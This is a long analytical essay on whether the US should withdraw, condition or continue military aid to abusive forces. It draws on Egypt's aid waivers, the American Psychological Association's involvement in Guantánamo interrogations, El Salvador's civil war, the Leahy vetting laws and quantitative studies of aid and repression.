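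The largest loss, $235 million, followed a scandal in Washington. The administration had already waived the conditions when prosecutors charged Senator Bob Menendez with taking bribes and acting as an agent of the Egyptian government. Other members of Congress then stopped the money. The $95 million in the 2023 row is hard to count as a penalty for failing the conditions. The State Department certified in September 2024 that Egypt had met them, but by January it was moving $95 million of Egypt's aid to Lebanon, according to L'Orient Today's *US shifts military aid to Lebanon from Egypt, letter says*.

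The September 2024 decision also waived the conditions on the other $225 million. The State Department cited Egypt's help in seeking a ceasefire in Gaza, according to ABC News' *US cites Egypt's help in Gaza as Washington sends full military aid*. It was the first time under Biden that Egypt had been granted the full amount subject to conditions (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued the most recent waiver in September 2026, releasing $320 million in military aid to Egypt from the 2025 budget. He cited Egypt's "helpful role" since the start of the American war with Iran but did not elaborate, according to The Times of Israel's *US waives human right conditions for over $300M in military aid*. The same week, Egyptian police arrested six journalists from an investigative outlet. ABC News' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320M in military aid* (2026)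 describes such waivers as routine under both parties. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Egyptian authorities systematically dismantled basic freedoms in 2025.

Other funders have behaved similarly. In August 2026 the European Commission paid Egypt €1.5 billion of a €4 billion loan, saying the country had met the required conditions. Al Manassa's *The show must go on* (2026) reported that the Commission's own unpublished briefing was full of criticism of Egypt's human rights record.

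### What ending the aid would change

DAWN concludes from this history that campaigners should stop asking for conditions and demand an end to the aid. Its advocacy director, Raed Jarrar, said in *'Conditioning' Support to Abusive MENA Governments Fails to Achieve Human Rights Reforms* (2021) that many campaigners had been "on autopilot" in assuming that conditions were the best strategy. DAWN also thinks conditions can do harm, because a government that needs to show progress will often release a prisoner known to the Western press, then arrest others to use in the next round of bargaining. DAWN presents this as a serious concern but gives no count of such arrests. If DAWN is right, a threat to cut aid could increase the number of people in prison.

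The claim that American aid adds to Egypt's capacity for abuse is weaker than the same claim about Yemen, where American tankers refuelled jets on bombing missions. DAWN argues that money is fungible, so each dollar of American support frees an Egyptian dollar for repression, but this is true only to the extent that Egypt would otherwise have bought the same weapons itself. American arms sales to Egypt since October 2023 include $4.7 billion for refurbishing tanks, while the abuses listed by the State Department include torture, arbitrary arrest and the prosecution of journalists, which depend more on jailers and compliant judges than on tanks. By DAWN's own account, American aid is also only a small fraction of Egypt's military budget.

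DAWN therefore puts at least as much weight on legitimacy. It describes the aid as a vote for the government's standing as a responsible member of the international community. Thanassis Cambanis, a journalist and the director of a foreign policy think tank, makes a similar point in *No Strings Attached*. He argues that military aid to these governments endorses their continuing to use their security forces as they have. This is plausible, but it is difficult to say how many arrests the endorsement makes possible, or how many fewer Egypt would make without it.

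DAWN also argues that the US would not have to give up its other interests in Egypt. The two governments could keep sharing intelligence about terrorists, since both want to stop them, and the US Navy could pay extra for priority in the Suez Canal.

### A threat that nobody carried out

Cambanis thinks Egypt would not reform even if it expected to lose the aid. He notes that it made no concessions during the year and a half when the US withheld weapons after the coup. He argues that rulers who depend on repression to survive will not give it up to keep aid. DAWN agrees that a government forced to choose between power and American money would give up the money.

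Andrew Miller of the Project on Middle East Democracy, a Washington advocacy group, drew nearly the opposite lesson in the *Los Angeles Times* article. He said Obama and Trump had lifted their holds before they could work, which taught Egypt not to believe the next one. He also said withholding aid had sometimes worked in the short term, for example in getting detained Egyptian Americans released. This doesn't contradict Cambanis as much as it seems to, because a ruler risks little by freeing a few prisoners but might lose his job if he allowed independent courts and a free press.

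Egypt seems to care more about the aid than DAWN and Cambanis imply. A government indifferent to the money would have had little reason to cultivate Menendez, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and whom a jury convicted in 2024. At a 2021 workshop that DAWN held with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, some participants argued that these governments go to great lengths to keep their aid free of conditions, according to DAWN's *Conditionality as a Tool for Human Rights Advocacy*. Egypt has also given in to an American threat it found credible. During the first Trump administration, it tried to buy Su-35 fighters from Russia but backed away when US officials threatened sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Egypt could do without the Su-35, and its air force already flew American, Russian and French aeroplanes.

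The Egyptian record is thus good evidence that small, temporary and inconsistent penalties do not produce reform. It is much weaker evidence about withdrawal, because the US has never withdrawn. Even the 2013 suspension was partial, and it began when Egypt's new rulers were fighting to consolidate power, probably the worst time to ask them to tolerate opposition. DAWN concedes that a full cut-off is untested and suggests that the US try one to see whether reforms follow. Governments elsewhere have gone further in cutting off armies, and a later section describes what those armies did next.

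The record supports DAWN's complaint about pretence. In 2013 the Obama administration declined to call the army's takeover a coup, because the law would then have required it to suspend aid. The conditions on aid gave American officials a reason to describe Egypt as better than it was. They would have had less reason to do so if Congress had ended the aid or given it unconditionally.

### Psychologists at Guantánamo

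Egypt gets its legitimacy from a foreign patron, but organisations can also get it from a profession. In 2002 the US military began assigning psychologists and psychiatrists to advise interrogators at its detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. That October, a psychiatrist and a psychologist there wrote a memo listing harsh methods interrogators could use. They warned that the methods might cause lasting harm, but commanders drew on the list when they asked Washington to approve harsher interrogation, according to a 2008 report by the Senate Armed Services Committee. Two other psychologists, working as contractors, designed the CIA's interrogation programme, which included waterboarding.

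The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the US, set up a task force in 2005 to decide whether its members could ethically advise interrogators. Six of the nine voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them. After meeting for one weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could. It barred them from taking part in torture or cruel treatment, required them to report any they saw, and said their involvement would help keep interrogations safe and ethical. The APA's board adopted the report within days.

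The American Psychological Association (APA) applied the case for staying inside to Guantánamo, one of the worst places to test it. A trained observer might well notice when an interrogator was losing control, and object, but the APA had not checked whether psychologists there were doing so. Michael Wessells, a member of its task force, resigned in early 2006 because he thought staying would help legitimise the association's silence about abuse.

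In 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen accused the APA of colluding with the government, the APA hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate. In his July 2015 report, he found that the APA's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had coordinated closely with the Defense Department so that the 2005 guidelines would not restrict the department's psychologists any more than its own rules already did. Some members of the task force had wanted to name forbidden techniques, but the task force's final report left them out. APA and Defense Department officials later worked together to weaken or defeat proposals within the APA to keep psychologists out of such interrogations.

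Hoffman concluded that the association's main motive was to please the Pentagon, which employed many psychologists and funded much of their work. He found no evidence that APA officials knew of a continuing programme of abusive interrogation, but they had good reason to suspect abuse and chose not to look into it. Behnke and several military psychologists rejected the findings and sued for defamation. Their defenders argued that Hoffman had given too little weight to rules against abuse that the Pentagon had adopted by 2005.

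Because the Pentagon needed the association's approval and the association wanted the Pentagon's favour, neither had much reason to ask what was happening in the interrogation rooms. Professional approval had practical value, since the Justice Department's legal opinions of May 2005 relied partly on monitoring by medical and psychological staff in concluding that the CIA's techniques were not torture. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association ruled that psychiatrists should not take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer psychologists as advisers because the two professions had taken different positions. The psychiatrists' refusal changed who did the job but didn't end it, much as George's would have.

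### After the psychologists left

The American Psychological Association's governing council voted 157 to 1 in August 2015 to bar psychologists from conducting, supervising, attending or assisting national security interrogations. By the end of that year, *The New York Times* reported, the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees. The association had no authority over the Pentagon, but military psychologists who breached their profession's ethics could put their licences at risk. The ban therefore achieved what the psychiatrists' earlier refusal had not, partly because that refusal had left the military with no obvious replacement for psychologists.

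It is much harder to show that the ban reduced abuse. In January 2009, more than six years before the ban, President Obama had limited all US interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, and the CIA's programme was over. A ban in 2005 would have been a better test. It might have deprived government lawyers of a useful argument, or the Pentagon might have found advisers with other qualifications. Hoffman investigated the association's conduct and did not try to work out how detainees would have fared without psychologists.

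A drawback of the ban was that it stopped military psychologists from treating detainees as well as from advising interrogators. The APA's policy allowed them to work at these detention sites only for the detainees themselves or for an independent human rights body. In 2018 some members proposed letting military psychologists provide treatment again, but the council refused. Supporters of the proposal thought that detainees should not lose care because of what other psychologists had done. Opponents doubted that a prisoner could trust a therapist who worked for his captors.

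Outsiders who leave also stop seeing what happens inside. In late 2002 Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, read records of an abusive interrogation at Guantánamo and alerted his director, who went to the Navy's top lawyer, Alberto Mora. Mora's protests helped persuade Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to withdraw his approval of the harshest methods in January 2003. Under a complete ban, Gelles might never have seen the records.

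Gelles did not work for the officers running the interrogations, though. He could report abuse through a separate chain of command, to people with the standing to challenge the Defense Department from within. The psychologists who advised interrogators had no such route, and the 2005 guidelines did not give them one. Withdrawing them would have deprived the profession of much less knowledge of abuse than withdrawing Gelles. Similarly, the US would lose little knowledge of how Egypt uses American weapons if it ended military aid, since successive secretaries of state have paid without securing the access that Congress asked for.

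## The case for staying only on conditions

In Yemen, American mentors could urge Saudi officers to change but had nothing to withhold if the officers ignored them. In Egypt, the United States did withhold money, though often for mixed reasons and rarely for long. Supporters of conditional engagement think neither effort combined a benefit the organisation wanted, a clear demand, and a credible threat to withhold the benefit until the organisation complied. They expect advisers to achieve little without this combination, whether the advisers stay or leave.

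American advisers were complaining about this long before Yemen. In 1963 Colonel Bryce Denno, the senior adviser to a South Vietnamese army corps, wrote that finding ways to increase US leverage was "the single most important problem facing us there", according to Defense One (2014). The political scientist Walter Ladwig argued in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (2016) that governments fighting rebels often resist the reforms their foreign backers want, because those reforms would weaken their own hold on power. He concluded that strict conditions on aid are crucial to getting them to comply.

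### How a threat to withhold aid works

Suppose that prosecuting a group of murderous officers would hurt a country's rulers, mostly by weakening the loyalty of the rest of the army, but that losing foreign military aid would hurt them much more. If the aid arrives whatever they do, they have no reason to prosecute. Unconditional aid may even make reform less attractive, since an army with a reliable foreign backer has less need of its own people's support.

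When the patron threatens to end the aid, the rulers should prosecute the officers if they see more than a 30% chance of losing it. In general, a threat works when p × A > C, where p is the chance that the patron will withhold the aid, A is the value of the aid at stake, and C is what the people who have to carry out the reform would lose by doing so.

A patron that threatens to withhold only a tenth of its aid will fail even if the rulers are certain to lose that share. Ladwig gave Pakistan as an example in a 2016 interview with Good Authority, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*. In 2009 Congress tied only about 10% of military aid to Pakistan's cooperation against militants, which was too little to matter. In 2011 it attached conditions to everything except humanitarian aid, but worded them so broadly that officials could always find some progress. A threat will also fail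 if the rulers would lose power by reforming, as Cambanis believes is the case in Egypt.

A patron that fears its client's collapse has trouble making credible threats, because the client knows about the fear. Ladwig pointed out that if an American president says on television that a government's survival is vital to the United States, that government is unlikely to believe him when he threatens to cut its aid. A government close to defeat values aid most, so A is high, but its patron is also most afraid to stop the aid, so p is low. Whether desperation makes a client more or less obedient depends on which effect is larger.

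The patron can try to avoid this by threatening to withhold something smaller that the rulers still care about, such as a prized weapon or support for one unit. It can also leave the decision to someone else. A diplomat who says "I would like to help, but Congress will cut you off" may be more convincing than one who threatens to do it himself.

A third option is to offer a reward for reform. The political scientist David Baldwin observed in 1971 that a threat is most burdensome to whoever makes it when it fails, while a promise is most burdensome when it works. If a patron promises extra helicopters and the client refuses to reform, the patron can withhold them without having to abandon the client. Ross and Dalton propose rewarding foreign armies in stages, starting with nonlethal training, then nonlethal equipment, then weapons and places at American staff colleges, and finally joint planning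 and operations. Both governments would agree on the stages in advance, in a plan covering at least five years.

An army that expects a penalty for abuses has a reason to hide the evidence, so its patron needs investigators. If it expects a reward for reform instead, it has to show the patron evidence of change, although it may stage that evidence. Rewards can also go to changes that would have happened anyway, or encourage a government to arrest people so that it can trade their release for a reward, as DAWN fears is already happening. Ross and Dalton acknowledge that the US has rarely tried their approach with foreign armies, so it rests more on hypotheses than on results.

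### Ladwig's comparison of promises and conditions

In *The Forgotten Front*, a book on the Philippines, Vietnam and El Salvador, Ladwig compares two ways a patron can influence a client government that depends on its aid. Under inducement, the patron gives aid and public praise first, hoping that a confident and grateful client will take its advice. Under conditionality, it gives aid only after the client has taken specific steps. According to a review from NDU Press (2018), he found that clients almost always complied when the US attached conditions, and never when it relied on inducement alone.

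Results differed sharply between conditions and inducements, but the evidence comes from only three countries. Washington used only conditions in the Philippines in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and almost only inducements in Vietnam before American ground troops arrived. The two governments differed in many other ways that could explain why one reformed and the other did not. El Salvador is stronger evidence because the US switched between the two approaches there while dealing with the same army in the same war.

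Some of the difference in compliance may also reflect when Washington chose to press, because governments tend to issue ultimatums when they think they have a good chance of success, and to attach conditions to things the client might plausibly do. Ladwig measures whether clients did what the US wanted, which could mean holding an election or reorganising the army's command, and a government could do both while its army went on killing prisoners.

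### Why American advisers prefer persuasion

Advisers seldom use conditions, which is odd if conditions work better. Rachel Tecott Metz of the US Naval War College tried to explain this in *The Cult of the Persuasive* (2023). She studied the American effort to build an Iraqi army between 2003 and 2011, using more than 100 interviews with US advisers and retired Iraqi generals, along with oral histories and declassified documents.

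Metz describes four ways an adviser can influence a foreign officer: teaching, persuading, attaching conditions to help, and taking command. Persuasion includes argument, setting an example, building friendships, and giving help in the hope of a favour in return. She found that American advisers rarely went beyond teaching and persuasion, even when the officers they advised routinely ignored them.

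Metz argues that advisers could see enough to enforce conditions and could make believable threats, contrary to what other scholars had suggested. Advisers attached to foreign units saw and reported corruption and neglect of training, and senior commanders often made excuses for these problems rather than hiding them. A senior adviser also had options between full support and abandonment. He could pause help to one division or speed up deliveries to another, and show over time that he kept his word.

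She blames the US Army's interests. The army sees ground combat as its real job and wants to keep civilians from interfering in its advisory missions. Cordial relations with a partner help it report steady progress to Washington. If an adviser suspends a training programme, newspapers may report trouble, the White House may ask questions, and the army has to interrupt its routines. The army therefore teaches its advisers that friendship works and that pressure is rude and likely to backfire.

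Metz studied attempts to make armies fight better, so her findings apply only indirectly to abuse. She also seems more optimistic about threats than Ross and Dalton, who cite Iraq as a case where American dependence on local forces made penalties impossible to enforce. The two views can both be right if the size of the threat matters. An adviser's threat to stop a battalion's supplies is believable and may well get its commander to stop his men selling equipment on the black market, but it is unlikely to get a government to put its generals on trial.

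### El Salvador, 1979–92

In October 1979 a group of reform-minded junior officers overthrew El Salvador's government, hoping to prevent a revolution like the one in neighbouring Nicaragua. They set up a civilian-led junta, but another faction soon took control of the army. The Carter administration tied its support to reform and elections, an approach Ladwig considers fairly successful. But the killing got much worse. An assassin shot Archbishop Óscar Romero in March 1980, and in December members of the National Guard murdered four American churchwomen. Carter suspended aid, then resumed military aid about six weeks later, when left-wing guerrillas launched a general offensive.

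President Reagan gave more aid and avoided public threats. To reassure Americans who feared another Vietnam, his administration limited military advisers to 55 and barred them from combat. The limit was a political commitment, and the official count left out some personnel, such as medical trainers. Salvadoran forces grew to more than 50,000 during the decade, or about 1,000 men for each permitted adviser. Small American teams worked at brigade headquarters, but they commanded nobody and could have seen little of what patrols did in the villages.

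American trainers had prepared a new rapid-reaction battalion, the Atlacatl. In December 1981 its soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers in and around El Mozote. At the end of that month, before the American press had reported the massacre, Reagan signed a law in which Congress made aid conditional on human rights. Every six months, the president had to certify that El Salvador was making a serious effort to respect them. Reagan signed the first certification in January 1982, the day after two American newspapers reported the massacre. He signed three more before vetoing an extension of the requirement in November 1983.

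By then his administration had accepted that inducement was not working. On 11 December 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush flew to San Salvador and told the country's president and its commanders that American aid depended on reform. He wanted them to remove particular officers linked to the death squads, the covert groups of soldiers, police and civilians who murdered suspected leftists. He also wanted them to let elections go ahead and to arrest an army captain over the murder of two American labour advisers. He gave them about a month to act on the death squads. The threat was more believable because Congress had already withheld 30% of that year's military aid until a Salvadoran court reached a verdict in the churchwomen's case.

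The army moved several of the officers to posts abroad. In May 1984 a jury convicted five guardsmen of murdering the churchwomen. José Napoleón Duarte, whose party received covert American funding, won the presidency the same month. The Catholic archdiocese's legal office, which kept its own count of killings, recorded a steep fall in death-squad murders between 1983 and 1984. American military aid more than doubled in 1984, so the government received a large reward as well as a threat.

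This is the case's best evidence that leverage saved lives, though it is hard to say how many. Political killings had been falling since 1981, partly because the squads had already killed or driven out many of their targets. The armed forces also kept killing civilians in guerrilla areas through bombing and ground sweeps. The churchwomen's trial met Congress's condition, which required a verdict, but went no further. The court convicted low-ranking men, and the officers who had protected them kept their careers.

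Once Duarte was in office, Congress and the administration largely stopped pressing. Ladwig says that reform then halted and political violence crept back.

### The Jesuit murders and the end of the war

In the early hours of 16 November 1989, during a guerrilla offensive in the capital, Atlacatl soldiers entered the Central American University and killed six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. Members of the unit had been training with US Special Forces days earlier.

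An American adviser helped to identify who was responsible. In early January 1990 Major Eric Buckland, who worked with the Salvadoran joint staff, told his superiors that Colonel Guillermo Benavides was behind the murders. A Salvadoran colonel had confided this to him about two weeks earlier. An outside investigator would probably not have learned this so quickly. But Buckland had waited before reporting it, and the head of the American military mission then took the story to the Salvadoran chief of staff, René Emilio Ponce, and named Buckland's source, who denied everything. Within days President Alfredo Cristiani admitted that soldiers had carried out the killings.

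In October 1990 Congress withheld half of the $85 million in military aid planned for the next year. It threatened to stop the rest if the government failed to investigate the murders properly or negotiate in good faith, and said it would restore the withheld money if the guerrillas refused to negotiate. President Bush released the withheld half in January 1991, after guerrillas shot down an American helicopter and killed two survivors, but delayed delivery to encourage the peace talks. That September a jury convicted Benavides and a lieutenant but acquitted the soldiers who had confessed to the shooting. The government and the guerrillas signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

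Ladwig credits the renewed conditions with getting relatively high compliance. They probably helped, but the offensive had also shown that neither side was close to winning, the Cold War was ending, and the United Nations was mediating. Any of these could have led the government to negotiate.

The truth commission set up under the peace agreement reported in March 1993. It had received more than 22,000 complaints of serious violence. Witnesses attributed about 85% of these to state forces and their allies, including the death squads, and about 5% to the guerrillas. The commission found that Ponce, by then minister of defence, had given the order to kill the university's rector, Ignacio Ellacuría, and leave no witnesses. Days later the legislature passed an amnesty, which freed Benavides.

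The table sets Ladwig's account of American policy beside the broad course of the killing.

| Period | American approach | Reform | Political killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Conditions | Some, including progress towards elections | Rose to terrible levels |
| 1981–83 | Inducement | Little | Very high at first, then falling |
| Late 1983–84 | Conditions | Officers moved abroad, guardsmen convicted, Duarte elected | Death-squad murders fell steeply |
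| 1984–89 | Inducement | Stalled | Well below the early 1980s, with some return of violence |
| 1990–92 | Conditions | Jesuit trial, peace agreement | Declined as the war ended |

The reform column fits Ladwig's argument well, but the last column fits it less well. More than half of the complaints that the truth commission analysed concerned 1980 and 1981, a period that began under conditions, and killing stayed far below that level in the later 1980s, when the US used inducement. What the US demanded may explain the difference. The clearest drop came when Bush made a specific demand about death squads and both the threat and the reward were large.

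People who favour staying can point out that Buckland learned what he did because a Salvadoran officer trusted him. The Atlacatl battalion is harder for them to explain, because it committed atrocities at both the start and the end of a decade of American training. Those who would leave can cite it as an example of outsiders adding to an army's capacity for abuse. They can also argue that pressure worked when Congress looked ready to cut aid. But the US never stayed away long enough to show what a full break would have done, and in early 1981 it returned as soon as the army seemed to be in danger.

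Supporters of conditions have the strongest argument in this case, although the reforms they can claim were modest. The Belfer Center's *Take the Money and Run*, another study of the war, emphasises stubborn elites, limited reforms and violence. No condition removed the senior commanders during the war, and Ponce became a minister after ordering the murders that led Congress to cut the aid.

### The Leahy law

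Most of the conditions on US aid to El Salvador applied to the whole government, so enforcing them meant risking the government's defeat. In the 1990s Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored rules that apply to individual units, so the US can cut off a battalion without ending aid to the rest of the army.

The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) describes two Leahy laws, one for the State Department and one for the Pentagon, that prohibit assistance to a foreign military or police unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. They need only information reliable enough to act on, which is a much lower standard than proof in court. Vetting starts at the American embassy and usually continues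 in Washington. When the US offers training to an individual soldier, officials must vet his unit too.

A barred unit can become eligible again through remediation. Under the State Department's law, the foreign government must be taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The Pentagon's law requires "all necessary corrective steps", but it has exceptions for disaster relief and for humanitarian or national security emergencies. The defense secretary can also waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances. According to CNA's *Responsible Arms Sales*, barred units can still receive remedial human rights training. That resembles what Lewis proposed for Yemen.

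The executive branch does not apply the Leahy laws to weapons that a foreign government buys with its own money, so the laws would not have stopped most of the sales to Saudi Arabia. They do cover weapons that the US pays for, as it does for Egypt and Israel, but American officials often cannot tell which unit will receive a shipment of ammunition. Since 2022, when officials cannot tell, the State Department has had to give the recipient government a list of barred units and get its written promise not to supply them.

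### Does vetting change conduct or move the aid?

Supporters of the law hope it will keep the United States from aiding abusive units and give foreign governments a reason to punish abusers. It could easily achieve the first without the second. If the US bars one brigade and equips another, the foreign government loses only some freedom over where to send the equipment. In terms of the earlier formula, the government as a whole has almost no aid at stake, while prosecuting officers still has a downside.

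When the US expanded its aid to Colombia around 2000, it created new counter-narcotics battalions out of soldiers it had vetted, partly because existing brigades had such bad records. Human Rights Watch reported in 2001 that on their first joint deployment the new battalions relied heavily on the army's 24th Brigade for logistics and intelligence. The US had barred that brigade over its human rights record, and Human Rights Watch found abundant evidence that it worked with right-wing paramilitaries. The ban had changed who received American helicopters, but the brigade kept operating and worked alongside the new battalions that flew in them.

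Another Colombian case is more encouraging. In 1998 an air force crew bombed the village of Santo Domingo and killed 17 civilians, and for years the armed forces blamed a guerrilla truck bomb. In 2003 the US suspended aid to the air unit involved, and Colombian courts later convicted members of the crew. American pressure probably made the case harder to suppress, although survivors and Colombian lawyers were pursuing it too. The difference between the two outcomes fits the theory, because an army can replace a barred infantry brigade fairly easily, while an air force has few units that can do what its main combat base does.

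The number of units that fail vetting does not show whether vetting curbs abuse. In the early 2010s, officials refused only about 1% of cases, according to State Department figures. Foreign governments might have cleaned up their units to qualify, embassies might have put forward units they expected to pass, or nobody might have had good information about what those units had done. A better test would compare abuses by barred units and similar unbarred ones over several years, using sources independent of both governments, and check whether abuse moved to other units.

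### The law in 2026

The law can only influence governments that expect the US to apply it, but the State Department has lost much of its human rights bureau, which oversees vetting. A reorganisation that began in 2025 closed most of the bureau's offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026). Congress has asked for a report on how this changed vetting.

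Israel is the most disputed case. The State Department's inspector general found a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units that receive American aid, according to McBrien's *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers* (2026). In an earlier classified report, the same office found "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza, according to American officials who spoke to the Washington Post and were cited in TRT World's *Classified US report finds 'many hundreds' of potential Israeli rights violations*. Josh Paul, a former State Department official, said in the same article that a single objection can block aid to most armies, but officials reviewing an Israeli unit must reach a consensus.

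L'Antidiplomatico's *Aiuti militari Usa a Israele*, an Italian news report, says that in April 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations. It decided that four had remedied them, and left the fifth eligible for aid while it discussed remedies with Israel. In September 2025 the department told Congress that the only units barred from aid it cannot trace were in Ukraine, Egypt and Jordan. The inspector general found that nearly half of American diplomatic posts had not answered the annual question about whether their host country received such aid.

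Charles Blaha, who directed two offices in the human rights bureau and now advises DAWN, argued in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful “Israel Exception”* (2026) that this was an illegal exemption. According to L'Antidiplomatico, he said Secretary of State Antony Blinken had reportedly refused to apply the law to Israel for fear of disrupting ceasefire talks. Blaha found that reason implausible, but the State Department gave a similar one in 2024 for waiving the conditions on Egypt's aid.

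## Whether training and aid change how armies treat civilians

The Leahy laws are based on the assumption that American help to abusive forces makes abuse worse. Since 2017, another American law has required every Pentagon programme that builds up a foreign force to include some training on human rights and the law of armed conflict. Congress presumably expected soldiers who learned the rules to be more likely to follow them. But as of 2019, officials had not evaluated how the human rights training affected the forces' behaviour, according to the political scientist Patricia Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy.

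Academic studies of whether training and aid change how armies treat civilians mostly use data on what the United States spent, sold or taught. These data can show something about the effects of the capacity and advice that outsiders bring, but much less about whether having outsiders there to witness abuse reduces it.

### Officers in American classrooms

*Military Aid and Human Rights* (Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell, 2017) compares American security programmes between 1995 and 2012. It focuses mainly on International Military Education and Training (IMET), which pays for foreign officers to study at American military schools. Congress changed the programme in the 1990s to put more weight on human rights and civilian control of the army.

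For each country and year, the researchers used five international news sources to count the civilians whom soldiers, police or state-backed groups deliberately killed during a wider conflict. They then tested whether countries that had received more American training or aid two years earlier had more or fewer of these deaths, after adjusting for income, population, type of government and general human rights record. Because more than 92% of the country-years had no recorded killings, they modeled separately whether a country had a violent conflict at all and how many civilians its forces killed.

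Each extra IMET student was associated with about 1% fewer civilian deaths. Total American military aid was associated with more deaths, about 6% more for each one-unit increase in the log of aid per person (slightly less than a tripling of aid, if the log is natural). Countries that spent more on American weapons and services through the Foreign Military Sales programme also killed more civilians.

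The IMET result looks too large to come from the teaching alone. If each student reduces deaths by 1%, 100 students reduce them by 63%, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. An army may have tens of thousands of soldiers, and it would be remarkable if sending 100 of them to American schools cut its killings by almost two-thirds within two years.

In a University of Kansas press release, *US international military training programs tied to fewer civilian casualties* (2017), Omelicheva said that middle-ranking officers absorb American values and then refuse to order or assist atrocities when they reach the top. She also said that this can happen without any threat to withhold aid, which would undercut the case for attaching conditions to aid. But this process would take longer than two years, because a major who goes home from an American staff college is unlikely to be running the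 army by then. A likelier reason for a difference that appears so quickly is that the US trains more officers from armies that are already behaving better, or stops inviting them when an army turns brutal. Omelicheva and colleagues tested for this kind of selection and found little sign of it except in total military aid, but they recorded only whether a country took part in a programme, not how many officers it sent.

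The training results also depend on the measure. When the researchers replaced killings with a broader index of torture, disappearances, political imprisonment and extrajudicial killing, every form of American assistance, including training, was associated with worse scores, though not every association was statistically significant. For one counterterrorism fellowship, more students were associated with fewer deaths, but higher spending was associated with more deaths. The article is inconsistent about whether spending on IMET, as distinct from the number of students, made a statistically significant difference.

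The study's comparison with arms sales is less direct than it sounds. Its total for Foreign Military Sales is $3.3 billion over 18 years, for about 144,000 trainees, but the US sold $69.1 billion of arms and services in 2012 alone, so the study's figure appears to cover only the training that governments bought along with their weapons. If so, the study mostly compares armies whose officers train at American expense with armies that pay for their own training, such as Saudi Arabia's, and these armies differ in much more than what their officers learned.

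Critics of military education often point to its worst graduates. One campaign group lists several hundred Latin American officers who attended the US Army's School of the Americas and were later accused of crimes including torture and assassination. The Pentagon disputes the list. Even if accurate, the list cannot show that the school made its students worse, because armies tend to send officers they expect to promote, who would have had more power to commit abuses whether or not they attended.

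### Weapons after civil wars

Sullivan, Blanken and Rice (2020), in *Arming the Peace*, asked what happens when foreign governments arm a state that has recently had a civil war. Such a state often needs stronger security forces to protect its citizens from criminals and remaining rebels, but its leaders may also use those forces against their opponents. If foreigners pay for the army, leaders depend less on taxpayers and have less reason to keep them content. Leaders can also give generals foreign weapons and money to keep them loyal, and the generals can then resist reforms that would reduce their power.

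The data cover 171 internal conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012, with yearly observations for up to ten years after each conflict. Gaps in the data reduced the main comparisons to 870 country-years from 64 countries. The researchers measured repression with a human rights score that combines many sources on torture, political killing and imprisonment, and corrects for monitors having become stricter over time. Scores in their data range from about −2.9 to 1.6, and higher scores mean less repression.

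Countries that had received military aid in the previous two years scored about 0.23 points lower than otherwise similar ones. Scores usually rose by about 0.06 points a year after a war, so this gap equals about four years of normal recovery. Arms imports were also associated with lower scores. By the study's estimates, doubling a country's average imports of weapons suited to use within its borders was associated with a drop of about 0.05 points, or roughly one year of recovery.

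A government planning a crackdown might order armoured vehicles first, so the vehicles would arrive before the repression without having caused it. The researchers tried to address this with an instrument, which is something that affects how many weapons a country imports but has no other connection to repression. They used imports of ships, anti-submarine weapons, air-defence systems and satellites. Anti-submarine weapons, for example, are of little use against protesters. But countries that import more of this equipment also tend to import more aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles, partly to keep their forces balanced. The researchers used the first group of weapons to predict imports of the second, and found that predicted imports were associated with repression to about the same degree as actual imports.

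The instrument helps only if ships and air defences have no other link to repression, which is doubtful. The researchers note that governments also buy such weapons because of corruption, prestige and the greed of their armed forces. An army powerful enough to get expensive ships may also be powerful enough to avoid prosecution for torture. In that case, countries that import more ships would be more repressive even if the armoured vehicles made no difference.

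The measure of military aid is cruder. A computer program searched about 14 million news articles for reports of one country giving military aid to another, and the study recorded only whether it found any, so a shipment of rifles would count the same as a team of resident advisers. Sullivan and colleagues argue that missing reports probably make the effect look smaller than it is, but if journalists pay more attention to aid for notorious governments, the effect could look larger than it is.

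In an additional check that compared each country only with itself at other times, both aid and arms still went with more repression, although the effects were smaller. This rules out fixed differences between countries as the explanation. But only arms imports made a statistically clear difference to how much a country's score changed between the first and sixth years of peace. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for weapons than for aid in general.

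The same article describes an encouraging but anecdotal case. Iraq's counterterrorism units once had a reputation for abuse and sectarian targeting. American trainers worked with them continuously for years, with special emphasis on human rights, and their reputation improved. These units received both weapons and close attention from resident outsiders, a combination that a yes-or-no measure of aid cannot identify.

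### Paramilitaries near Colombian bases

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from within one country, Colombia. Dube and Naidu's *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* covers 1988 to 2005, when the US gave Colombia nearly $5 billion in military aid to fight drug trafficking and left-wing guerrillas. Right-wing paramilitaries, which had begun as private armies for drug cartels and rural landowners, were fighting the same guerrillas. The paramilitaries were illegal for most of this period, but many army officers helped them.

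American aid to Colombia went to army brigades, which operated from bases in particular municipalities. Dube and Naidu compared 32 municipalities with long-standing bases to about 900 with none. If aid strengthened the paramilitaries through the army, paramilitary attacks should have risen more near the bases whenever aid rose. Their data on attacks came from a database of more than 21,000 episodes, which drew on newspapers and on reports from Catholic priests in remote areas.

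A 1% increase in American aid was associated with an extra rise in paramilitary attacks near bases equal to about 1.5% of the national average. Doubling the aid added about one attack every ten years in each municipality with a base. This increase was about equal to the average Colombian municipality's total rate of attacks, and a single attack could be a massacre.

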